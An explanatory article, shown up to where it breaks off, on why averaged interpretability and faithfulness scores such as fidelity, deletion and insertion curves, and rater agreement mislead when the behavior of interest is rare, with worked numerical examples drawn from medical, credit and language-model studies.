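# Why interpretability evaluations break down on rare behaviors

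## Why does an average score say so little about a rare behavior?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained model computes. A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers. An engineer who reads those numbers directly learns almost nothing about why one loan applicant received a high risk score and another a low one. Researchers therefore build simplified accounts of the computation, called explanations.

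Explanations come in several kinds. A feature ranking orders the parts of an input by how much each contributed to the output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such rankings. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of one input, and SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. A stand-in model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the original either around one input or across a whole dataset. A neuron label is a short phrase, such as "names of rivers", that describes the inputs that make one internal unit active. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a particular task. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, to predict whether some property holds.

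An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does, and how evaluators measure it depends on the kind of explanation. For a stand-in model, they run it and the original on the same inputs and count how often their answers match. For a circuit, they use ablation, replacing the output of every component outside the circuit with an uninformative value and checking whether the answer stays the same. For a feature ranking, they remove the top-ranked features and see how the output changes. For a neuron label, they check whether someone who reads the label can predict when the neuron is active. For a probe, they compare its predictions with known answers.

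Most of these procedures end in an average. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, give the usual definition for stand-in models, under the name fidelity:

fidelity = (1/N) × the sum, over N cases, of L(B(x), E(x))

Here B is the original model, E is the explanation, x is a case, and L measures performance, for example 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. Every case counts equally in the sum, however important it is to the reader.

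### Positives, negatives and the two-by-two table

A positive case is one in which the behavior or class of interest occurs, and every other case is negative. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of cases that are positive.

Medical screening supplies a compact example. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on RARE25, a competition to detect early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in images of the esophagus. One team tested its model on a fifth of the 3,095 public images, which it had kept out of training. It reported an accuracy of 97.25%, a recall of 0.6562 and a precision of 0.7778. Those figures correspond to the following counts:

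| | Neoplasia present (positive) | Neoplasia absent (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 21 true positives | 6 false positives | 27 |
| Model does not flag it | 11 false negatives | 581 true negatives | 592 |
| Total | 32 | 587 | 619 |

The standard measures are all ratios of entries in this table:

- Prevalence is 32/619, or 5.2%.
- Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is (21 + 581)/619, or 97.25%.
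- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives the model catches: 21/32, or 65.6%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 21/27, or 77.8%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives the model wrongly flags: 6/587, or 1.0%.

The model missed about a third of the lesions even though its accuracy was above 97%. A program that never flagged anything would have been 94.8% accurate. Adding another thousand negative images of the same sort would change accuracy and precision, which mix the columns of the table, but not recall or the false positive rate, which each use a single column.

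Most classifiers give each case a numerical score and flag it when the score passes a threshold, so each threshold yields a different table. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes all of these tables. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on prevalence because each comparison pairs one positive with one negative.

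### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluation covers N cases at prevalence p. It then contains pN rare cases and (1 − p)N common ones. If the explanation's mean score is S_rare on the rare cases and S_common on the common cases, the scores add up to (1 − p)N × S_common + pN × S_rare. Dividing by N gives

overall score = (1 − p) × S_common + p × S_rare

The identity is exact for any score that is a plain average over cases. The rare cases can change the overall score by at most p, which is the gain from going from total failure to perfection on them.

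If 100 of 100,000 cases are rare (a prevalence of 0.1%), an explanation that matches the model on 99% of the common cases and none of the rare ones is right 98,901 times and scores 98.9%. An explanation that does equally well on the common cases and also matches the model on every rare one is right 99,001 times and scores 99.0%. In most published tables, the two scores would differ by one in the last digit.

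Reporting the overall score to more decimal places would not help much, because it is one number that depends on two unknowns, the accuracy on rare cases and the accuracy on common ones. An explanation that is right about all 100 rare cases and 98.9% of the common ones is right 98,901 times in total, the same as the explanation that fails on every rare case.

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between real explanations. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with one of two names. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under one form of ablation, a circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly and 15.2% of its errors. A circuit found by automated search agreed on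 99.1% and 41.7%. Putting these figures into the identity gives an overall agreement of about 98.8% for the manual circuit and 98.6% for the automated one. Choosing by overall agreement would therefore favor the manual circuit, even though it reproduces just over a third as many of the model's errors as the automated one.

An average can overstate how faithful an explanation is for a group even when that group isn't especially rare. Balagopalan and colleagues trained stand-in models for classifiers that predicted income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and criminal reoffending, then computed fidelity separately by sex or race. For disadvantaged groups, it was up to 21% lower than the average over everyone. Rearranging the identity shows that the overall score exceeds S_rare by (1 − p) × (S_common − S_rare). When a group makes up half the cases, the overall score is halfway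 between the two groups' scores. When it makes up one case in a thousand, the overall score is almost equal to S_common, so it exceeds the rare group's score by nearly the whole difference between the two groups.

### Weight, sampling and baseline

Rarity damages an evaluation in three ways. It gives the behavior little weight in the average, leaves the evaluator few positives to work with, and changes the score that a worthless explanation would receive. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

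Evaluators rarely test every case, and a sample may include few or no examples of a rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one example on average. The chance of drawing none is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of drawing exactly one is about the same. So roughly three times in four, the evaluator has either no score for the behavior or a score based on a single case, which can only be 0% or 100%.

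Even a few dozen positives give only a rough estimate of recall. If the images in the esophagus table are treated as independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 95.6% to 98.3%. The interval for recall, which is based on 32 positives, runs from about 48% to 80%. Jaspers and colleagues had the same problem when ranking the competition's final entries. They drew 1,000 resamples of the hidden test set, each with all 23,176 negative images and about 230 positives, one for every hundred negatives. The winning team came first on the competition's main measure in only 60% of the resamples.

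A larger random sample gives a more precise score for the rare cases, but it doesn't increase their weight in the average. With 100,000 cases, an evaluator can expect 100 positives and can estimate a rare-case score near 50% to within about ten percentage points. With ten million cases, there are about 10,000 positives, and the margin shrinks to about one point. But at any sample size, the expected gap in overall score between an explanation that is right about every rare case and one that is wrong about every rare case is 0.1 points. The extra data help only if the evaluator scores the positives as a separate group, or stratum. Otherwise, the overall average becomes more precise but still depends almost entirely on the common cases.

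The baseline problem would remain even with unlimited data. An explanation that carries no information about the behavior still receives some score, and on many measures that score depends on how common the behavior is. Ballegeer and colleagues give the example of a credit dataset in which 16.95% of borrowers default. A random classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 at any default rate, but its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) is 0.1695 on this dataset, the same as the default rate. They also use the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, for which lower is better. Its uninformative baseline is p × (1 − p), the score from predicting the overall default rate p for every borrower.

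| Prevalence | Agreement, always answering "no" | Average precision, random scores | Brier score, constant prediction | AUROC, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

As the behavior becomes rarer, a stand-in that always answers "no" scores better on agreement and the Brier score, and worse on average precision. A figure such as 99% agreement or 0.3 average precision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how rare the behavior is. In the example with 100,000 cases, if the model answers "yes" only on the 100 rare ones, this stand-in reaches 99.9% agreement and outscores both of the explanations described earlier.

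AUROC avoids the moving baseline, but the ROC plots it summarizes can mislead on imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) showed in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this happens because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier labels correctly. With 99,900 negatives, a specificity of 99% still means 999 false alarms. The winner of the RARE25 competition had an AUROC of 0.920, but at the threshold that caught 90% of the positives, its precision was 0.320 on a test set with one positive in eight and 0.035 at one in a hundred.

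### How research on rare classes met research on explanations

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long worked on imbalanced data, datasets in which one class is much smaller than another. They usually focus on improving the classifier, which tends to perform poorly on the small class. Standard remedies include discarding some common cases, weighting errors on rare cases more heavily, and generating artificial rare cases, as the SMOTE technique does.

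Interpretability developed largely apart from research on imbalanced data. In *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data*, Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the fields' different objects of study. Interpretability methods mostly explain a model's decision about a single case, whereas researchers on imbalance want to know how an entire class behaves, including how far it overlaps with others and which of its members are outliers. They found few interpretability techniques designed for imbalanced data. They also objected to summarizing performance on all classes in a single number, even one meant to correct for imbalance, such as balanced accuracy.

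Adaptations began to appear. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, a 2022 study of clinical prediction, changed the reference data that SHAP uses to fill in for missing features. With equal numbers of examples from each class, the feature-importance plots contained fewer abnormal points.

A larger group of studies tests whether explanations stay stable as the rare class shrinks. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) found in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as imbalance increased. Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to more types of model. They resampled the training data to default rates between 1% and 30%, retrained each model 25 times at every rate, and compared the resulting feature importances for the same loan applicants. SHAP importances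 varied more as defaults became rarer, particularly once they fell below 5% of the training data. But balancing the classes is not always safe. On one dataset with a natural default rate of 6.74%, raising the rate to 25% or more also made the explanations less stable.

Artificial rare cases raise a similar concern. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) describes as unexplored how SMOTE, a method for generating such cases, affects the stability of explanations. *K-IPO* (2026) proposes a generation method that accepts a new batch only if it preserves the original ranking of feature importance.

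Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, examined the rare class directly. Their neural network predicted frost damage in Polish municipalities, and about 1% of the records contained such damage. On the test data its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.00 for the frost-free class and 0.51 for frost. They then checked, for frost cases only, whether the ranking of features stayed the same after small changes to the input. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 depending on the explanation method. This stability is useful to measure, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a method could return the same wrong ranking every time.

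Conversely, an explanation may change because the model did. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, observe that evaluations of explanation methods rarely take imbalance into account. Using British primary-care records in which about 0.6% of patients had lung cancer, they trained models on sets of equal size but with different proportions of cancer cases. LIME and SHAP gave noticeably different explanations for the same patients across these models. However, the balanced training set held 6,730 cancer cases, while the one with the natural proportion held 82. Models trained on such different numbers of cases may well rely on different features, in which case faithful explanations should differ too.

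Their analysis of LIME does give a reason to expect explanations to be wrong about the model itself. LIME explains a case by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of that case. If the network outputs "no" almost everywhere, most altered copies of a positive case will also get a "no", and the simple model will mainly describe the negative outputs around that case. Its ranking of features may then leave out whatever produced the "yes". The argument is strongest for a network that outputs only "yes" or "no", because graded probabilities would still show which alterations made a "yes" less likely.

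## What happens to deletion and insertion curves when the class is rare?

A test of faithfulness should give a poor score to a feature ranking that leaves out whatever produced a rare "yes". A good ranking starts with the features the model relied on, so the output should fall early as an evaluator removes features in order. When the class is rare, however, the size of the fall depends on much more than the ranking.

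### How the curves work

An evaluator computes a deletion curve for one input x, which has d features, and one class c:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with an uninformative value, such as a black pixel, and record the model's probability for class c.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the probability again, and continue until nothing of the input remains.
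4. Average the recorded probabilities to get the area under the curve.

As a formula, with p_c for the probability of class c:

deletion area = (1/d) × the sum, over k = 1 to d, of p_c(x without its top k features)

A low area is good. The insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features, most important first, so a high area is good:

insertion area = (1/d) × the sum, over k = 1 to d, of p_c(the blank input plus the top k features of x)

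Deletion and insertion tests often use different replacement values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows a common convention for images, using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. It also considers a combined score, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

Two related scores come from research on text classifiers, where an explanation is often a set of important words known as a rationale. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the evaluator removes the rationale. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator keeps only the rationale:

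comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = p_c(x) − p_c(the rationale alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For rankings, *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) averages both scores over every removal step. Comprehensiveness then equals the starting probability minus the deletion area. If both tests use the same replacement values, sufficiency equals the starting probability minus the insertion area, apart from a small difference at the ends of the curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

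Class rarity interferes with these scores in four ways, each derived from the definitions above. Researchers have tested some steps in these derivations, but mostly on datasets without a very rare class.

### Most scores concern the common class

The evaluator has to choose the class c, and the standard choice is the class the model predicted. Shanklin and colleagues define the scores this way, as does PyHealth, an open-source library for medical machine learning. If the model rarely predicts the rare class, the evaluation will rarely score explanations for that class.

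The model flagged only 27 of the 619 esophagus images. If an evaluator scored an explanation of the predicted class for every image, 592 of the scores, or 96%, would concern the answer "no neoplasia". These would include the scores for the 11 lesions the model missed, so the evaluator would learn why the model classified each lesion as healthy, but not whether it had detected any evidence of disease.

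*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) measured how much a text classifier depended on words that people had marked as important. In six datasets, this measure, called comprehensiveness, often varied sharply between classes. The most extreme case was a set of Wikipedia comments that people had checked for personal attacks. Annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks but under 5% in other comments, where there was usually nothing to mark. An average over both classes would mix a test of real evidence with a test of nearly empty rationales.

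*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) includes a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. It masks each rationale, computes an F1 score for each class using the model's original predictions as the correct answers, and averages the scores. The positives for a rare class are therefore only the inputs that the model originally assigned to it. To include missed cases, an evaluator must track the rare class's probability on every input labeled positive, whatever the model predicted. Many of those inputs will start with a low probability.

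### A low starting probability guarantees a low deletion area

Suppose the model gives an input a probability of 0.05 for the rare class. If removing features never raises that probability, every point on the deletion curve is at or below 0.05, and so is the area under it, whether the features are ranked perfectly, randomly or in reverse. Since a lower area counts as better, all three rankings look excellent compared with rankings for an input that starts at 0.95.

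The effect shows up in a small model with ten features, two of which carry evidence for the class. Each multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 4.36, so together they multiply the odds by 19. Removing a feature removes only its evidence. When the classes are equally common, the two features raise the odds from 1 to 19, a probability of 0.95. When there are 361 negatives for every positive, a prevalence of 0.28%, the same evidence raises the odds from 1/361 to 19/361, a probability of 0.05.

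| Order of the features | Deletion area, prevalence 50% | Deletion area, prevalence 0.28% | Insertion area, prevalence 50% | Insertion area, prevalence 0.28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two relevant features first | 0.531 | 0.004 | 0.936 | 0.046 |
| Random order, on average | 0.735 | 0.019 | 0.780 | 0.023 |
| The two relevant features last | 0.891 | 0.041 | 0.576 | 0.008 |

Deletion scores are biased in favor of the rare class. Lower deletion areas are better, and even the worst possible order for the rare class has an area of 0.041, compared with 0.531 for the best possible order at equal prevalence. Insertion and comprehensiveness are biased against the rare class, because its best order reaches an insertion area of only 0.046 and its comprehensiveness can't exceed the starting probability of 0.05.

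The contrast is just as strong within one model. An input with a probability of 0.05 for the rare class has a probability of 0.95 for the common class, and the two deletion areas add up to 1 for any order of removal. The highest area any order can reach for the rare class is 0.041, so the lowest for the common class is 0.959. A perfect explanation of the common class therefore scores much worse than a completely wrong explanation of the rare class.

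The combined score, insertion minus deletion, avoids rewarding the wrong order, but its range shrinks when the class is rare. The best order scores about 0.405 at equal prevalence and 0.043 at 0.28% prevalence. Inputs with low starting probabilities would barely affect an average over many inputs.

Edin and colleagues showed that the range of attainable scores varies across models and inputs, though not for rare classes. For short restaurant reviews, they tried every possible order of removal and found the lowest and highest scores that each input allowed. On the same dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

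They also built two linear models whose correct feature rankings they knew exactly. The correct ranking scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness on the first model and 0.90 on the second, where the score was higher because the model relied mostly on a single feature. So starting probability is only one reason the attainable range varies.

### Rescaling magnifies small disturbances

One correction is to divide the deletion area by the starting probability, so that curves starting at 0.05 and 0.95 both start at 1. But the division also enlarges output changes unrelated to the ranking, such as the effect of covering a pixel with a slightly different shade of gray.

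A disturbance of 0.01 is about 1% of a starting value of 0.95, but 20% of a starting value of 0.05. Using the same disturbance for both is fair for many models, because a small shift in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), changes a probability of 0.05 by about as much as it changes one of 0.95. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, they will partly cancel in the area under the curve, but a disturbance from a masking pattern that affects the whole curve won't.

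Edin and colleagues rescale in a different way, using the limits for each input:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Trying every order is feasible only for short inputs, so for longer ones a search keeps a limited number of promising orders at each step. The correction substantially changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. But it also divides by a small number when the starting probability is low. In the ten-feature example, the range of deletion areas is 0.36 wide at equal prevalence and 0.038 wide at 0.28% prevalence, so an error of 0.005 in the area is about 1% of the first range and 13% of the second.

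For a single input, this rescaling can't change which of two rankings does better, because both scores are shifted and divided by the same amounts. It can change which does better on average, because inputs with narrow ranges count for more. Rescaling rare-class inputs therefore gives more weight to the scores that small disturbances affect most. This conclusion rests on a calculation of error size and still needs an experiment that repeats the test with different replacement values at low starting probabilities.

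### A blanked input often returns the majority answer

A model that receives no information about a case should predict the base rate. If 0.28% of cases are positive, it should give a blank input a 0.0028 probability of being positive. The deletion curve for a confident "yes" must therefore end near zero, whatever order the parts of the input are removed in. The curve for a confident "no" should end near one, because the probability of "no" for a blank input is 0.9972.

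The order of deletion still determines how early the score falls, so the endpoint alone doesn't make a random ranking look good. The problem becomes serious when damage to any part of the input pushes the model toward the common answer. Suppose an image has ten patches, and covering any one of them lowers the log-odds of the rare class by 1, whatever the patch shows. A rare-class image that starts at a probability of 0.95 drops to 0.49 after three patches and 0.05 after six. Its deletion area is 0.25 for every possible ranking. A common-class image that starts at 0.95 for its own class has an area of 0.997. The ranking carries no information in either case, yet it looks faithful for the rare class and worthless for the common one.

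Insertion is a harder test than deletion for the rare class in this example. It starts from a blank input, for which the model gives the rare class a very low probability, and that probability stays below one half until eight of the ten patches are restored. The insertion area is 0.35. For the common class, the model already classifies the blank input correctly, so almost any ranking passes the insertion test.

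Carton and colleagues observed this default in a classifier for personal attacks, which answered "no attack" when given no words. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one", and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency, on a reversed scale where 1 is best, and 0.0 for comprehensiveness. To correct for the default, Carton and colleagues measured the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and on no text, which they called the null difference, and expressed each score relative to it.

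After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input. In a fact-checking dataset, the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims mostly disappeared. A gap remained in two other datasets, so the default answer can't explain every difference between classes. Like other rescalings, the correction works poorly when the blank input gets nearly the same probability as the full one, because the divisor is then close to zero.

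Rarity isn't the only reason a model defaults to one class. Carton and colleagues also trained a model on sentence pairs split evenly among three classes, and it still developed a strong bias toward one of them. A blank input also doesn't always produce the most common class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) covered patches of photographs with black squares and found that ResNet-50, an image classifier, increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", because the squares themselves served as evidence for those classes. For a detector of one rare class, drift toward any other class has the same effect as drift toward the majority class, but a mask that resembled the rare class would push the curve upward.

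The same study shows that such drift can badly damage the test. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME had ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, removing regions in random order changed predictions about as quickly as following LIME's ranking. They then used a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches and can omit some of them entirely. When they omitted patches instead of blackening them, LIME's ranking clearly outperformed the random one. The photographs covered many classes of similar frequency, so the experiment shows that masking can make random rankings look faithful, but it doesn't measure how much rarity adds to the problem.

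Hand-built networks give further evidence, because their designers know which features matter. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network that counts pixels of certain colors and responds unpredictably to colors outside its design. Tests that replaced pixels with such colors became unreliable, even though the network's normal behavior was fully known.

### Which corrections help?

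Before computing any curve, an evaluator can run the blank input through the model and record the probability of the rare class. If that probability is close to zero, part of every deletion score on a positive case comes from the model's low default. The evaluator can also remove parts of the input in random order and compare the resulting curves with the ranked one to see how much of the drop the ranking produces.

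For a given input, the curves for random orders start and end at the same values as the explanation's curve. An evaluator can draw 99 random orders and report how many the explanation beats, which avoids comparing areas across inputs with different ranges. In the ten-feature example at 0.28% prevalence, the correct order has an area of 0.004, compared with 0.019 for random orders. In the ten-patch example, every order scores 0.25, so the control shows that the test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

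The random-removal control has its own flaw when the features are pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that random removal should be the weakest strategy if masking only removes information. But randomly scattered masked pixels can disrupt a model more than a solid masked region, which makes a good ranking look worse than chance. Comparing the explanation with the ranking for a different image would help, because both would mask regions of similar shape. Jain and colleagues did something similar by also testing explanations they had produced for other models.

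Changing from probabilities to log-odds removes the cap that a low starting value imposes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a class are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the class = log of the prior odds + log of the strength of the evidence

The prior term is the same before and after deletion, so it drops out of the change in log-odds. In the ten-feature example, the average fall in log-odds is 2.80 for the best order, 1.62 for a random order and 0.44 for the worst, at both prevalences. The prior cancels exactly only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the masks add no false evidence. The cancellation does not correct for a mask that pushes every positive toward "no".

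The name "log-odds" can mislead, however, because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the change in the logarithm of the probability. Removing both relevant features in the example lowers the log-odds by 2.94 at either prevalence, but it lowers the log-probability by 0.64 at equal prevalence and by 2.90 at 0.28%. Measured by log-probability, the explanation therefore looks more than four times as strong for the rare class as at equal prevalence. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) instead explain the raw score a network computes for a class before converting it to a probability. In a two-class network with a single output, this score is the log-odds.

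Log-odds also become unstable when an evaluator has to estimate a small probability by running the model repeatedly. If the true probability after deletion is 0.0028, most sets of 100 runs will contain no positive answer, so the estimated probability will be zero and its log-odds undefined.

PyHealth lets users restrict the evaluation to positives. The user supplies a function, the sample filter, that assigns each case one of three labels. PyHealth scores the explanation as it stands for "positive" cases, reverses the signs of the feature scores first for "negative" cases, and leaves "ignore" cases out of the average. To study a rare class in a two-class model, the user can label cases above a chosen probability "positive" and all others "ignore".

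The filter receives only the model's probability, so it selects predicted positives. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the 11 missed lesions in the esophagus example and keep the 6 false alarms. An evaluator who wants the true positives must select them by label before running the tool and confirm that the score follows the rare class even when the model predicts the common one. According to the documentation, the breakdown by percentage of features removed also gives negative cases a value of 0. If a user averages those zeros with the real scores, and only one case in a hundred is positive, the result will be a hundred times too small.

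Scores also depend on the replacement values. One of PyHealth's options replaces a removed feature with its mean over the current batch of cases. When 1% of the batch is positive, that mean is almost the mean of the negatives, so each deletion makes a positive case look more like a typical negative. If the batch contains only positives, the replacement is a typical positive value, and deleting an important feature may hardly change the output. The same explanation can therefore receive different scores depending on the other cases in the batch. A report should state the reference values, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for attribution studies generally.

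A more ambitious correction is to teach the model to cope with missing features. An earlier method, ROAR, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from the training data and retrains the model. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that the pattern of removed features can reveal the class to the retrained model, and that every explanation method requires its own retraining. Their alternative uses random masks, which carry no information about the explanation:

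1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of each input.
2. For each test case, take the features that the explanation marks as important.
3. Remove a random selection of them, never exceeding the share used in fine-tuning.
4. Record the average fall in accuracy.

If an input has 1,000 features and the explanation marks 400 of them, a 10% limit means the evaluator removes at most 100 of those 400 at a time. The copy was trained on inputs with that much missing, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to result from the lost evidence than from the masking itself.

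Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by degrading an explanation method in steps with random changes, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered that order more reliably than earlier scores. The simplest earlier score, the fall in accuracy after removing everything the explanation marked, was sometimes higher for random explanations than for correct ones.

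Their design varied the quality of the explanations, not the rarity of a class. At a prevalence of 0.1%, fine-tuning on natural data shows the model one masked positive for every 999 masked negatives, so it may learn little about recognizing a damaged positive. The fine-tuned copy may also behave differently from the original on the rare class, so an evaluator should at least confirm that it still answers "yes" on the positives the original caught. The evaluator also needs to compute the score on positives alone, where the fall in accuracy is a fall in recall. With 32 positives, each changed answer moves recall by about three percentage points.

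Fine-tuning can prevent the predicted probability from falling too early, while most of the evidence is still present. But even perfect fine-tuning wouldn't stop it from falling to the base rate on a blank input, because the base rate is the correct prediction there.

### Do the explanations themselves become less reliable?

A poor score might be accurate if explanations really do get worse as a class becomes rarer. The strongest evidence of instability comes from a synthetic experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026). They generated data with ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between features in the same group. They trained 30 models at each class ratio and checked whether the models agreed on which feature in a pair was more important.

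| Positives to negatives | Unstable pairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 |
| 1:3 | 19 |
| 1:5 | 20 |
| 1:10 | 20 |
| 1:20 | 20 |

Caraker and colleagues suggest that a small class constrains training less, which lets models reach similar accuracy using different features. A second experiment, with balanced classes and a correlation of 0.9, supports the idea that the amount of information matters: deleting 10% of the data values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

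As with the lung-cancer models, disagreement between models doesn't make any one ranking unfaithful. The paper's central theorem is that a ranking of strongly correlated features can't be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. The experiment reached its ceiling at a ratio of 1:5, so it can't show whether 1:1,000 is worse. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust a general claim about which feature "drives" a rare outcome, but a weaker reason to distrust an explanation of one particular model.

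In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) report a result that seems to point the other way. They studied why a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refuses some harmful requests and answers others. They fitted a simple linear model of refusal to the network's internal features, then ranked 200 training examples by how much each would shift that linear model. The ranking barely changed between a natural set of requests and a balanced one, with a rank correlation of 0.862 and about 40 of the 50 most influential examples in common.

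This was a mild test of imbalance. Refused requests, the larger class, made up 62.6% of the natural set. Habibi and colleagues discarded some of them to make the balanced set, which was three-quarters as large as the natural one. The two sets evidently shared most of their requests, including nearly all of the smaller class. The method also ranks training examples, whereas deletion tests evaluate rankings of input features. When the evaluation set shrank to 2,000 requests, the rankings became substantially less consistent. Both experiments are compatible with the view that explanations get worse when informative cases are scarce, and that the class ratio matters mainly because it makes those cases scarce.

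The frost study by Vascotto and colleagues also compared two ways of altering an input. One added random noise, and the other moved each feature slightly toward its value in a similar real case. Random noise made explanations less stable for both classes, especially the rare one. A deletion test that fills gaps with arbitrary values may therefore disturb rare cases more than common ones, even before the default answer has any effect.

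Vascotto and colleagues also averaged the explanations of 100 slightly altered copies of each frost case and compared the average with the original explanation. The mean rank correlation ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across four methods. But they had discarded every altered copy that changed the model's prediction. A rare positive often lies close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", and the discarded copies are the ones that would show how the explanation behaves there. The results, which they call preliminary, also come from a single dataset with about 300 frost cases in the test set.

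Having few positive examples can corrupt the model as well as the explanation. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is equally likely to take either value. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positive cases is 2^(1 − n). With five positives that is 1 in 16, so about six of 100 such features would take the same value in every positive by chance. A large number of negatives will show that most of these matches are coincidences, but not when the feature is rare among negatives, as a copyright tag on an image might be. A model may then rely on the tag to recognize the rare class, and a faithful explanation should rank the tag first, even if that looks implausible to an expert.

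## What does 99.9% agreement mean when the answer is almost always no?

An agreement score measures how often two sets of answers match. It doesn't require blanking or damaging inputs, so it avoids the main problems of deletion curves. Researchers use it to measure the fidelity of stand-in models. They also use it to check labels, by testing whether two people, or two language models acting as judges, mark the same cases as showing a behavior. An audit of a rare behavior often needs both checks, because someone has to label the positives before anyone can score an explanation on them.

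When nearly every answer is "no", two raters can match on almost every case without ever flagging the same one.

### Two raters and 10,000 cases

Suppose two raters look for deception in the same 10,000 transcripts, and each flags 10. Let a be the number of transcripts both flag, b the number only the first flags, c the number only the second flags, and d the number neither flags.

If the raters share five flags, then a, b and c are all 5 and d is 9,985. Raw agreement is (a + d)/10,000, or 99.9%. If they share none, a is 0, b and c are both 10, and d is 9,980, which gives 99.8%. Raw agreement is therefore only a tenth of a percentage point higher when the raters share half their flags than when they share none.

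Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, describe it as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed from consideration:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from raters who flag the same number of transcripts at random. Here each rater flags 0.1% of the transcripts, so two random raters would both flag a transcript with probability 0.001² and both pass it with probability 0.999², which gives a chance agreement of 0.998002. Kappa is therefore 0.000998/0.001998, or 0.50, when the raters share five flags, and about zero when they share none.

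Two alternatives keep the same formula but change the chance term. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at one half when there are two possible answers, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. The other is AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives its general formula. For two answers, that formula makes chance agreement 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases the raters flag.

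Positive agreement leaves out the cases that neither rater flagged:

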